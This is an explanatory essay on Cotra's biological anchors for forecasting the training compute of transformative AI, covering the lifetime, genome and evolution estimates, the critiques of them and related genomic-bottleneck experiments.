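The physicist Jennifer Lin raised a different kind of problem in her review of Cotra's report, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. The amount of compute determines how long a search can run, but not which designs it will try. To rerun evolution, a developer would have to specify a set of possible brains that includes at least one good enough, along with a way to connect each of them to a body and a world. If the set contains no solution, the search will fail whether it uses 10^41 FLOP or 10^60.

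Lin thought that evolution searched a much larger space than the algorithms of 2020 covered, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". In the brain, signals run backwards as well as forwards, connections change during life, and the rule for updating its state from one moment to the next looks more complicated than in artificial networks. She suggested estimating the size of such a space and then how much compute various search methods would need, with an exhaustive search as the upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt did not feel able to attempt the calculation.

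An exhaustive search is unlikely to give a useful limit. A design with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10^30 possible versions, and testing each one for a raw human lifetime of 10^24 FLOP would take 10^54 FLOP. Even 100 choices is far fewer than the billions of bits in a genome. Evolution instead kept small improvements that were useful at the time and built on them. A developer therefore needs a search space that contains a full solution and in which partial solutions already work better than none.

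A developer could avoid specifying the search space by simulating chemistry, since DNA and the laws of physics already define that space. But this would require the atom-by-atom simulation, which takes 10^60 FLOP or more. The lower figure of 10^41 makes sense only if somebody already knows how to describe brains at the level of neurons, in a form that evolution can vary. Lin's and Sempere's objections are therefore connected, because a developer who knows less about what to search has to simulate more of nature.

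Cotra openly assumed most of the difficulty away. She thought it likely that, within a few years of trying, researchers could find a way to train a transformative model using 2020 algorithms and an amount of compute between that of a single lifetime and that of all evolution. She acknowledged that her model is of little use to anyone who finds this improbable. The success of neural networks since then supports her assumption by making a rerun of evolution unnecessary, but it gives no reason to think that 10^41 FLOP would have been enough for one. It seems best to treat the figure as a large, memorable amount of search rather than a proven ceiling.

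### One lifetime: 10^24, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP

The lifetime calculation starts from the speed of the brain. Cotra took this from a report by Joseph Carlsmith, published on the website of Coefficient Giving, the current name of Open Philanthropy. One of his methods counts signals. Electrical spikes arrive at the brain's synapses about 10^14 times a second in total, and Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for each arrival. Taking 10 gives 10^15 FLOP/s. He compares this with other methods, such as scaling up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already match, and warns that none of them directly shows the minimum a machine would need. Multiplying by the first 32 years or so of life gives the raw lifetime figure:

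10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra didn't think it would be enough, so she multiplied it by about 1,000 to allow for inefficient methods, which gives 10^27 FLOP. She had two main reasons. First, many AI models were already using orders of magnitude more data than a person takes in during a lifetime. Second, in a comparison of natural things with human-made equivalents, the human-made versions typically took 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run and 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture. She thought a brain's speed was a bit like the energy needed to run something, and a lifetime of learning was more like the energy needed to manufacture it.

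The last adjustment brings the median to about 10^28 FLOP, the figure in Cotra's final forecast. Her estimate was a wide distribution, and its lower values implied that a training run no larger than those of 2019 could already have produced transformative AI. The largest run of that year used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. Since no run had produced transformative AI, she reduced the probability of the low values, which raised the median. If a forecaster rules out the lowest fifth of a distribution, for instance, the new median is the old 60th percentile.

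The same observation is a large part of why Cotra gave the anchor only 5%. Even with the factor of 1,000, the anchor implied a good chance that somebody could have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Several companies could afford that, and none had done it. Her other reason was that, under the formula for the neural network anchors, a total this low would require a model that ran on about 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, at least a thousand times less than the brain, and learned from feedback that arrived within about ten seconds. She thought it unlikely that human designs would be so much more efficient than the brain.

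### The missing algorithm

Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that companies couldn't have bought transformative AI at any price in 2019 because they lacked the algorithm. If the brain's method is as different from today's neural networks as he assumes, the formula for those networks doesn't apply to it either.

This answers the argument from AlphaStar well, but it also changes the question. Cotra was asking how much compute would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. The failure of large companies to build transformative AI is relevant evidence for that question, and a low weight for 10^24 FLOP is sensible. Byrnes is asking how much would be enough after a discovery that nobody has made yet. Both can be right, and Byrnes hesitates to call it a disagreement because Cotra had explicitly set Byrnes's assumptions aside.

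His objection to the factor of 1,000 is more direct. Carlsmith has already converted the brain's activity into operations on a computer, so the inefficiency of computers is part of the 10^15 FLOP/s. Adding a further allowance for inferior human technology counts the same loss twice. Byrnes illustrates this with electricity. On the supercomputer figures he used, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 200 kilowatts, against 20 watts for a brain. The simulation is then 10,000 times less efficient, and it would make no sense to multiply by another 1,000 because human inventions in general are less efficient than natural ones. (A commenter pointed out that modern AI chips need only a few hundred watts for this many operations. The logic is unaffected.)

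The argument succeeds against Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods. It is weaker against her point about data, because Carlsmith's figure doesn't account for how much a learner gets out of each experience. If developers copy the brain's algorithm, as Byrnes imagines, their system should learn from about as little data as a person does, and no allowance is needed. If they keep using a method that needs a thousand times more experience, they will need the extra compute to process it.

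Even the comparison of data depends on what is counted. GPT-3 was trained on far more words than any person reads, but a commenter on the post estimated that about 10^16 bits enter a person's eyes by the age of 30, compared with about 10^13 bits of training text for Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind.

Byrnes expects the right factor to be well below 1 once people have spent a few years improving their programs, because simulating neurons is a roundabout way to run the algorithm they carry out. For example, a single line of code that computes a sine wave might replace thirty neurons that pass a wave of activity around in a loop. He made a similar case in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he treats the brain's own computation as a good upper bound. This is plausible for circuits whose purpose is known, but nobody can yet write the shorter program for most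 of the brain.

Byrnes expects one or two full-length runs and many small studies, but these affect the total much less than the choice between a factor of 1,000 and a factor below 1. AlphaStar trained for 14 days, so a full-length run ten times larger would take only 140 days at the same speed, and the simulated learner would live through about 80 seconds per real second. This assumes that developers can divide the work among as many chips as AlphaStar used. If they can't, simulating a lifetime of experience could take years. Byrnes guessed that turning a first rough version of the algorithm into an industrial system would take perhaps three to six years, a little less than neural networks needed between 2012 and 2019.

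### How 2026 training runs compare

Leading developers seldom publish the compute of their largest runs, so this comparison relies on a trend. Epoch AI gives 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM, a language model that Google trained in 2022. At Astral Codex Ten's growth rate of 3.6 times a year, a leading run in 2026 would use about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is several hundred times the raw lifetime figure of 10^24. The lifetime figure with the allowance for inefficiency, 10^27, is about 2.5 times as large as the projected run, and the final median of 10^28 is about 25 times as large. The evolution anchor is more than fourteen orders of magnitude larger than the projected run.

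The figure of 10^28 FLOP is for 2020 algorithms, however, and better algorithms reduce it. If the requirement halves every three years, it is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026, still several times more than a leading run uses. If it falls by two-thirds every year, it is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and leading runs are well past it. Whether developers have reached Cotra's lifetime anchor therefore depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

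Training runs passed the raw lifetime figure with PaLM, which did not transform the economy. That counts against the idea that a lifetime's worth of compute is enough with any reasonable neural network, but not against Byrnes's view, because he thinks the necessary algorithm hasn't been found yet. Larger training runs can't test his claim about how little compute that algorithm would need, though they could make the claim unimportant by producing transformative AI some other way.

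## The genome anchor, between one lifetime and all of evolution

The genome anchor falls between the lifetime anchor, which counts the computation of one brain, and the evolution anchor, which counts that of every nervous system that ever lived. It estimates the compute needed for a search that a developer might deliberately design. The search would keep the basic structure of evolution, in which a small set of inherited instructions succeeds or fails by how a whole life turns out, but it would use gradient descent instead of random mutation. Cotra's median estimate was about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

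### From base pairs to FLOP

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits of information, and eight bits make a byte:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 7.5 × 10^8 bytes

Cotra takes this as the number of parameters, one for each byte, and puts it into the same formula as the neural network anchors. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the values she used in her video-game example, the amount of data is:

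1,700 × (7.5 × 10^8)^0.8 = 2.1 × 10^10 data points

Each data point lasts between one and 32 subjective years, with a typical value of about five years, or 1.6 × 10^8 seconds. The model runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for the brain. A single data point therefore takes:

10^16 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This is slightly more than the raw lifetime figure, because the model runs ten times faster than a brain for about a sixth of the time. Multiplying by the number of data points gives the total:

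1.6 × 10^24 FLOP × 2.1 × 10^10 data points = 3.4 × 10^34 FLOP

The result is about ten times Cotra's median. She ran the calculation over a range of values for every input, including K and α, so her median need not equal the product of the central values. The medium-horizon anchor has a similar gap, with central values that give about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, seven times her median. The ranges for K and α probably explain both gaps. The genome median corresponds to about 2.5 data points per parameter, whereas the formula with central values gives nearly 30. With one data point per parameter, the total would be 1.2 × 10^33 FLOP, close to the rounded figure of 10^33 in Epoch AI's summary.

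### Replacing mutation with gradient descent

Gradient descent would use each life to estimate which way to move all 750 million parameters, so a developer might need far fewer lives than evolution did. Cotra's median covers about two billion lives of five years each, roughly a fiftieth of the number of people who have ever lived.

The lives still have to be long, as in the long-horizon anchor, because the search is for an efficient learner. Epoch AI adds that evidence about how good a genome is arrives rarely, so a short horizon would not fit the comparison with evolution. This is why Cotra has only one genome anchor but three neural network anchors.

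Long lives also make training slow. Cotra expected that long-horizon training in general would require running the model thousands of times faster than human thought. At 1,000 times human speed, a five-year life takes just under two days. If feedback comes only at the end of a life, a year of training allows about 200 rounds of improvement, each with ten million lives run in parallel. Ordinary training runs usually make many thousands of updates, so 200 may be too few however much compute each round uses.

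### Is the middle position meaningful?

On a logarithmic scale, Cotra's genome median is close to the middle of the range between one lifetime and all of evolution. The midpoint between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP is about 3 × 10^32, a tenth of the genome median. If the lower end is instead her adjusted lifetime figure of 10^28, the midpoint is 3 × 10^34, ten times the genome median.

Dividing each anchor by the compute of one lifetime gives its implied search multiplier, with a lifetime standing in for a full-length training run:

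| Anchor | Median FLOP | Multiple of the raw lifetime figure, 10^24 | Multiple of the adjusted lifetime figure, 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 or 10^28 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^7 | 10^3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^5 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^6 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^14 | 10^10 |
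| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^17 | 10^13 |

The multiples of 10^24 are easier to interpret. The adjusted lifetime figure includes a thousandfold allowance for inefficient methods, while the genome anchor includes only a tenfold allowance, applied to the speed of the model. Their ratio therefore reflects both the amount of search and two different guesses about inefficiency. Without its tenfold allowance, the genome anchor comes to about 300 million raw lifetimes. For the neural network anchors, the ratios are an even less reliable measure of search, because much of the extra compute is spent processing the large amount of data those networks need rather than on trying out designs.

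The genome anchor's multiple of three billion is the product of three numbers: ten for the faster model, about one-sixth for the shorter life, and roughly two billion data points. The last of these matters most, and it comes from the size of the genome. The middle position is therefore an accident of the inputs. Nothing in the derivation refers to the evolution total, and a different choice for any input moves the result:

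- Nothing in biology makes a byte the natural equivalent of a parameter. One parameter per bit would give 6 billion parameters and about five times as much compute.
- If only a tenth of the genome matters for the brain, the compute falls by a factor of about six. Cotra noted that a more careful version would have to estimate this share.
- If a one-hour horizon is enough, the total falls to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the adjusted lifetime figure.

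Genome size is also a poor guide to how much information it takes to specify a nervous system. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 10^8 base pairs, or 2 × 10^8 bits. A complete list of which neurons connect to which would take at most 9 × 10^4 bits, according to *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). The genome could hold about 2,000 copies of that list. At one parameter per byte, the worm would have 25 million parameters, several hundred for every possible connection between its neurons.

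The order of the anchors is better supported than the genome anchor's exact position. A search that judges designs by whole lifetimes has to use more compute than one lifetime, and it should use less than evolution did if gradients are much more informative than survival. But those two limits are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so they leave a wide range of possible positions.

### A small architecture or a small share of the data

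Cotra saw two ways the genome anchor could be right. One is that researchers could design a transformative model with only about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters within a few years of trying. She was very sceptical of this. An ordinary network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, which it might do a few times a second, but the genome-sized model would need about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second.

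A model like that has to reuse each parameter an enormous number of times, as a genome does when one set of genes guides the growth of billions of cells. Researchers can build ordinary networks without understanding how the brain works, since training fills in the details. With about 400,000 times fewer parameters, they would have to supply much more of the structure themselves, which would make the work more like conventional programming. Cotra also argued that if such compact models were easy to build, researchers would already be using them, because they would save a lot of training compute. Even if someone found a suitable architecture, there was little evidence that gradient descent could search it well. Training might need more data than the formula predicts, or might not work at all.

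The other possibility is that developers train an ordinary, very large network, and the genome indicates how many of its training data points have to be long. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters would need about 6.5 × 10^14 data points with the formula's central values. If two billion of them, or three in a million, have to last for years, they would account for almost all the compute. The rest, at Cotra's short-horizon median of 10^31 FLOP, would add less than 1% to the total.

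Cotra found this more plausible, and it resembles how developers now train language models. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a summary of research done at Epoch AI, notes that pretraining has a horizon of one step, while later training on human feedback arguably has a longer one. It suggests estimating the compute for each phase separately. It tentatively concludes that horizon length is too hard to measure for forecasters to use. A person learning to run a company, for example, probably gets most of the useful feedback in much less than a year. Starting with easier tasks can also reduce the long-horizon training needed. Both points suggest that the genome anchor is too high, since almost all its compute goes to episodes that last for years.

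Cotra tested the anchor against the AI of 2020. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size, so on the genome view a mouse needs the same 7.5 × 10^8 parameters. She reworked her video-game example, in which each data point is an hour of play, with one data point for each of these parameters:

10^11 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 data points = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

At Cotra's price for computation, this would have cost less than $3 million, compared with $200 million for an ordinary network. Researchers had tried to build such fast learners and had not come close, which she took as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. That is a fair reading for the version with a small architecture. The evidence is weaker against the version with long training data, because a developer also has to know how to build suitable games and combine the long episodes with the rest of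 the training, and few people had tried that at this scale.

She gave the anchor a weight of 10%, mostly because of the second version. Language models have since become much better at learning from their prompts, but they are large networks trained mainly to predict text, so their improvement supports short horizons more than it supports either version of the genome anchor.

### What fits in a genome

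The genome holds less than a gigabyte, which is far too little to list the connections in a human brain. Estimates of the gap vary with how much information each connection holds. *Lost in translation*, a paper on how much of the brain's architecture people can share, compares 6 × 10^9 bits in the genome with 10^14 bits in the synapses, a ratio of about 17,000. This assumes that each synapse stores a single bit, which the paper calls implausible. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that the wiring of the cortex alone, with its 10^10 neurons, would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome holds. *The next evolution of AI begins with ours*, a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory article about their study, puts the capacity of the cortex at 280 terabytes, enough for 32 years of high-definition video, compared with about an hour for the genome.

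The gap shows that genes cannot specify the connections one by one, but that alone does not mean people learn everything else. A short rule can produce a large structure. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Neurons can also find their targets by chemical markers on the surfaces of other cells, and the cortex repeats similar modules many times. A brain could therefore have 10^14 connections and still contain little information, if simple rules produced them all.

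But an adult's brain holds a lot that no rule in the genome could produce, such as knowledge of a particular language and of particular people's faces. *Lost in translation* concludes that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person, because the genome is too small to specify it. Those differences come from experience and from chance events during development. Most of what an adult knows has to come from experience, which is why Byrnes objected to the anchor. He thought the anchor would make sense if people learned nothing during their lives.

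The objection is not quite right about the compute, because the genome anchor includes the lives themselves, at full brain speed, and so counts the computation used in learning. One reader of Cotra's draft remarked that adding the lifetime anchor to the genome anchor leaves the total almost unchanged. Byrnes has better reason to doubt that a network with a genome-sized set of weights could store what a person learns.

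### Born knowing how

A small set of inherited instructions can account for a lot of behaviour. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, argued that most animal behaviour is innate and does not depend on clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. Two closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and young mice fostered by the other species still dig like their biological parents.

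Zador contrasts this with training a network to recognise images. One system needed more than 10^7 labelled examples, and a child who asked a question every second would take months to collect as many. He doubts that a better learning method could close the whole gap, because many animals function well within a million seconds of birth. An animal that is competent at birth has an advantage over one that needs a month of practice, provided both end up equally good. Learning is worth the delay when the environment changes quickly. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit trees are.

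This is evidence against forecasts that treat one lifetime as all the compute needed to produce a competent brain, since some of the brain's abilities come from evolution. The size of evolution's contribution is less clear for people than for spiders. Zador calls humans an outlier that spends perhaps more time learning than any other animal. He also points out that innate and learned abilities often work together. For example, monkeys raised without seeing any faces prefer faces when they first see them, but they still have to learn to recognize individual ones.

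Zador calls the genome's limited capacity a *genomic bottleneck* and suggests that it is useful. A genome with no room for detail can keep only the most important wiring rules, which may help a brain cope with situations its ancestors never met.

### The genomic bottleneck experiments

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, built this idea into artificial networks. They used a large network to do a task and a much smaller "genomic" network to produce the large network's weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely representing the chemical markers on a real neuron. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. Applying it to every pair generates all of the large network's weights.

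The researchers trained the two networks in turn:

1. They trained the large network on its task for several steps.
2. They trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with this approximation and started again.

They describe learning in the large network as the inner loop and changes to the genomic network as the outer loop, and used gradient descent for both. They then tested the large network as generated by the genomic network, before any further training. The tests used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten categories. Random guessing scores 10% on both.

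| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score with no further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

With 322-fold compression, a genomic network of about 2,000 parameters was enough to generate a network that read digits well. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the genomic network had stored wiring rules as well as the general size of the weights. The method also worked on two larger image collections, and the researchers report good results in video games such as Space Invaders.

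Later work supports the same conclusion. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a variant in which the genome stores a range of likely values for each weight instead of a fixed number. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), recurrent networks with compressed weights performed as well as directly trained ones on both tasks tested.

These results are good evidence that a small genome can carry useful innate abilities, but much weaker evidence for the genome anchor. The cortex would need roughly 400,000-fold compression, and a network with 600,000 weights is too small to test that because fewer than two parameters would be left. Bigger networks may be easier to compress if they repeat the same modules, as the cortex does, but the table shows less compression on the harder task.

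Training the compressed version did not save compute either, because every weight of the large network still had to be trained, and then the genomic network as well. Cotra's calculation depends on the assumption that the amount of data needed scales with the number of parameters in the genome. The experiment did not test this, because all the data went to a full-sized network.

The compressed networks also did not learn faster. On the photographs, they started from a higher score and then improved along the same curve as a network trained from scratch. A genome for handwritten digits slightly slowed learning to recognise pictures of clothing. Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better, but only for the first layers of the network, which pick out simple visual features. For those layers, the compressed weights helped more than a direct copy of the original weights,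 as Zador's argument would predict. Compressed versions of the last layers made learning worse. These findings are discouraging for the anchor, because the ability Cotra had in mind was efficient learning of new skills.

Midler and Vazquez (2026) got a much larger gain in learning speed in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. They object that earlier bottleneck models pass learned weights from one generation to the next, which real animals don't do. In their method, each network inherits starting weights and then learns by gradient descent, and whether it reproduces depends on its score after learning. Its offspring inherit a slightly altered copy of the starting weights, without anything the parent learned.

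In one test, networks had to learn which attributes belong to which items, in a set that included birds, fish and plants. A network with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 passes through the data. After 4,000 generations, this fell to 148. Selection had improved the networks' ability to learn but had not given them the skill itself, since they still could not do the task before training on it. In a separate pole-balancing test, the evolved networks lasted about five of 1,000 time steps, no better than an untrained network.

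The eLife editors rated the evidence as incomplete and thought it unclear how far the method differs from earlier ones. The tasks were very small, and the search took 4,000 generations to save about 1,450 passes per network. Still, this experiment is closer than the image experiments to what Cotra described, because it selects networks by how well they learn during their lifetimes. But she also described a small genome and gradient descent in the outer loop, whereas this experiment's genome is as large as the network and its outer loop uses random changes. None of these experiments combines those two features with selection for fast learning, so the central claim of the genome anchor is still untested.

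### The cell that reads the genome

Another objection, from a reader of Cotra's draft, is that a genome is useless without the right cell and womb. Somebody who had the DNA of a small dinosaur, for example, probably could not grow one in an ostrich. If much of the information is in the cell or the womb, 750 megabytes is too low an estimate.

The same reader then replied that one type of womb can produce all the inherited variety in a species, so most of the information must be in the genome. But as was pointed out later in the discussion, the womb could still supply a large amount of information that is the same for everyone. A better reply is that nobody has suggested how a womb could convey detailed wiring instructions to a brain. Some very premature babies also develop normally, so the last 10 to 15 weeks in the womb are probably not essential. And the cell's machinery is largely built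 from instructions in the genes, so counting it separately would count much of the same information twice.

The objection bears more on how hard the design is to find than on the size of the genome. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed code inside a generative model, a program that produces new examples of something it has learned. The code evolved over many generations, and each individual decodes it as it develops. A compressed code is useless without a decoder that suits it. Shuvaev and colleagues designed their decoder by hand, choosing the number of layers, the labels for the neurons and the rule for turning two labels into a connection. A developer who wanted a genome-sized model of the brain would have to find a decoder that does what a growing embryo does, and Cotra's formula has no term for the compute needed to find it.

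### More parameters than bytes

GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had about 1.5 billion parameters, twice as many as the human genome has bytes. GPT-3 had 175 billion. The number of parameters is not the main obstacle in the genome anchor, because developers had already built models this large before Cotra wrote her report.

However, the anchor requires few parameters combined with a lot of computation and very long episodes. GPT-3 performed roughly 10^12 FLOP per subjective second, ten thousand times less than Cotra's figure, and was trained on next-word prediction. Its size is therefore not evidence that anyone had tried what the anchor describes.

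It does not refute the anchor either. On Byrnes's mapping, a language model's weights correspond to synapses, and 175 billion weights is still far fewer than 10^14 synapses. The genome corresponds to the model's design and settings, whose code usually takes up much less than 750 megabytes. Gradient descent does not normally write that code, and researchers did not need two billion simulated lives to find it.

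## Whether human research replaces evolutionary search

Researchers wrote the code behind GPT-3 by reasoning, borrowing from earlier work and running experiments. If they can find the design for transformative AI in the same way, forecasters need not count all the computation that evolution used to find the brain. But "research replaces evolution" can mean three different things, and each affects a forecast differently:

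- Research replaces the compute of the outer loop. People find the design mostly by thinking, so the search multiplier stays close to 1 and a forecaster can count the final run alone.
- Research reduces that compute. People still need many trials, though far fewer than natural selection did. If the trials add up to 99 full-length runs, the total rises by two orders of magnitude, compared with the 13 or more between the lifetime and evolution anchors.
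- Research turns compute into calendar time. People need few trials because they spend years working out what to try. The compute total stays low, but the date depends on how long the ideas take.

### Byrnes's three ingredients

Byrnes made a detailed case that human research will replace evolutionary search in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle about the same range of problems as a person. He argues against the picture in which developers build AGI roughly as evolution built the brain, by writing a search program and running it at enormous scale to find an intelligent program. He defines this picture by three ingredients and doubts that all three will be present when somebody builds AGI.

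He calls one of them "Outer + Inner". People write an outer algorithm, which searches automatically for an inner algorithm. In a program that learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm looks at the screen and chooses moves, while the outer algorithm edits it until it plays well. (Byrnes's outer algorithm is not always the outer loop. In the Pac-Man program it is gradient descent, which works within a single training run.)

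"Outer As Lead Designer" means that the outer algorithm does most of the design work and people can't tell how the result operates. For example, a trained network might plan by searching through a tree of possible moves, even though its programmers had never thought of tree search and didn't know the network was using it. A program that only adjusts the learning rate or the number of layers does not qualify, because people designed the algorithm whose settings it adjusts.

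The remaining ingredient, "Inner As AGI", means that the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself once the search has finished. If evolution is the search, people meet this condition, because a person can work out the answer to a hard question without any further evolution.

Byrnes thinks AGI could well arise with only two of the three ingredients. Without the lead-designer ingredient, developers would write the algorithm and tune it with automated search, as he expects them to. Without the last ingredient, the system would keep learning while it worked, as people do. His claim is therefore narrower than the title suggests. In the discussion below the essay, he allowed that AGI might be only a few more outer-loop searches away, though he doubted it.

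### The genome as source code

His preferred analogy matches the genome to the code that people write:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running the Pac-Man player |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the player |
| How an adult thinks and acts | How the trained player behaves |

A lifetime again corresponds to a whole training run, as in his comments on Cotra's draft. The table has no row for evolution because the engineers who write the code take its place.

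One reader suggested adding a row with genomes competing over millions of generations on the biological side, and code libraries competing over thousands of days for customers, academic prestige and researchers' attention on the AI side. This seems a fair addition. Natural selection needs a source of new variants and a way to test them. Engineers are much better than random mutation at producing variants, but the learning algorithms they produce still have to be tested, which takes compute.

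### Flying machines and short algorithms

Byrnes argues from history that engineers who copy nature's designs do not copy the evolutionary search that produced them. People who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied flying animals and aerodynamics, then built and tested designs, rather than breeding thousands of body plans in a simulator. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds. Researchers who work on artificial photosynthesis use automated search only for narrow questions, such as which molecule to put in a particular place. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms. AlphaStar, for example, combined many learning methods, and people wrote all of them, except perhaps for the values of some settings.

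A commenter objected that machine learning differs from aviation because it already relies on huge automated searches. The commenter said that trained models had improved enormously while the algorithms that train them had changed very little. Byrnes conceded that arguments from other fields "only go so far". The aviation example is also better evidence that human research reduces the number of trials than that it eliminates them, since the Wright brothers tested more than a hundred model wings in a wind tunnel.

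He also has a more general reason to expect people to design the learning algorithm. Automated search works best for programs that need little compute to run and are very complicated. An image classifier, for example, can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write down by hand. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but works by a few general principles, such as "if you've seen something, it's likely that you'll see it again". People can write those principles down, and a search that had to run the algorithm millions of times would take an enormous amount of compute.

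Byrnes adds that a program found by automated search would probably run slowly. If a network needs to sort a list and its programmers don't know this, the search may find a way to sort by multiplying matrices, which takes far more computation than ordinary sorting code. He expects a slowdown of many orders of magnitude for an AGI made of several different parts. A commenter expected much less than a factor of ten, because developers can choose an architecture that suits their chips. A tenfold slowdown would multiply the compute needed for the final run and for every full-length trial by ten.

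### How much a slow search can learn

Byrnes also argues that an automatic search that works like natural selection would gain too little information to invent a learning algorithm that its programmers would never have thought of. Such a search would run a candidate algorithm from scratch until it understood the world, score the result, edit the algorithm and start again. A human brain takes years to build up common sense, and Byrnes thinks an early AGI algorithm would need at least weeks or months, and possibly more than a year. Because each run would take so long, the search would gain "only dozens of bits of information".

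A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a trial shows only whether the latest change helped, it gives at most one bit. With two months per trial and one trial at a time:

10 years × 6 trials a year × 1 bit = 60 bits

Sixty bits can pick out one option from about 10^18, which is enough to choose values for six settings with a thousand possible values each. The search could therefore tune an algorithm that people had already designed, but it could not write a new one. A program of 10 kilobytes, or a few hundred lines, holds up to 80,000 bits, which would take 13,000 years at this rate. The 6 billion bits of a human genome would take a billion years.

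Developers could make up for the shortage of information by running trials in parallel, but only with a huge amount of compute. If they test 1,000 versions at a time and keep the best, each round gives about 10 bits, because 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Ten years allows 60 rounds, which would give 600 bits and take 60,000 full-length runs, for a search multiplier of about 60,000. A more efficient search that gained one independent bit from every run could yield 60,000 bits, nearly enough for the small program.

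Shorter trials help too. If each took an hour, a developer could run about 88,000 in ten years, one after another. Byrnes's argument works only if an hour of training reveals little about what an algorithm would learn over months.

Human researchers can learn more from a trial than its final score. They can inspect a failed run, form a hypothesis and test it on a small model, and they already know a good deal of mathematics and neuroscience. With only final scores, they would fail too, because they have to wait for the same slow trials. Their knowledge also shapes automated searches. When a critic pointed to a search that had rediscovered a known learning rule, Byrnes replied that its designers had made sure the rule was among the options.

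The argument from bits is convincing against an automatic outer loop of full-length trials, but it doesn't show that people will succeed where the search would fail. It also implies a limit on how much compute people can use. A team that runs full-length trials one at a time for ten years can finish only 60, which adds less than two orders of magnitude to the total. Such a team is limited by time, so the argument mainly supports the view that research replaces a compute requirement with a calendar-time requirement.

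### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky on the biological total

Byrnes's essay is about how developers will find the design. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) makes a broader objection, in a dialogue with several forecasters, some of them imaginary. One character calculates that all brains before modern humans performed a total of 10^43 operations, a figure Yudkowsky was recalling loosely from about 2006. Yudkowsky answers that people who invent AI designs will use computation so differently from evolution that comparing the two amounts is pointless.

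He draws an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argues that if we can validly compare the computation that brains and AI systems use, we should be equally able to compare their energy. The energy comparison looks absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks the computation comparison seems reasonable only because we don't know how a brain uses computation, or how the first AGI will.

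The analogy is a weaker objection to measuring a training run in FLOP than to measuring evolution that way. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers gave them more training compute, and Astral Codex Ten judges that this relationship has mostly held since 2020. Extra watts help only by powering more computation. Forecasters therefore have some reason to measure the inner loop in FLOP, but they have no similar evidence for the outer loop, because nobody has measured how much animal computation is equivalent to one good idea from a researcher.

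Yudkowsky also argues that the evolution total was bound to be too high. People keep learning more about how to build AI and rarely lose that knowledge, so the compute required by the most efficient known method should keep falling. A forecaster who centres an estimate on the evolution total and allows for equal errors in both directions ignores this.

Karnofsky accepts much of the criticism but draws a different conclusion. He agrees that developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by blind trial and error, and he doesn't expect a single "master run" that teaches one model the hardest tasks. He also accepts that the anchors leave out factors that are sure to matter, such as the difficulty of setting up suitable training tasks. He therefore uses the anchors to put bounds on the date. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers will be able to afford extremely large runs, with models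 ten times the size of a brain. They will also have had forty years to find something cheaper. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then. He gives a probability of about 50% that it arrives by 2060 and at least 10% that it arrives by 2036.

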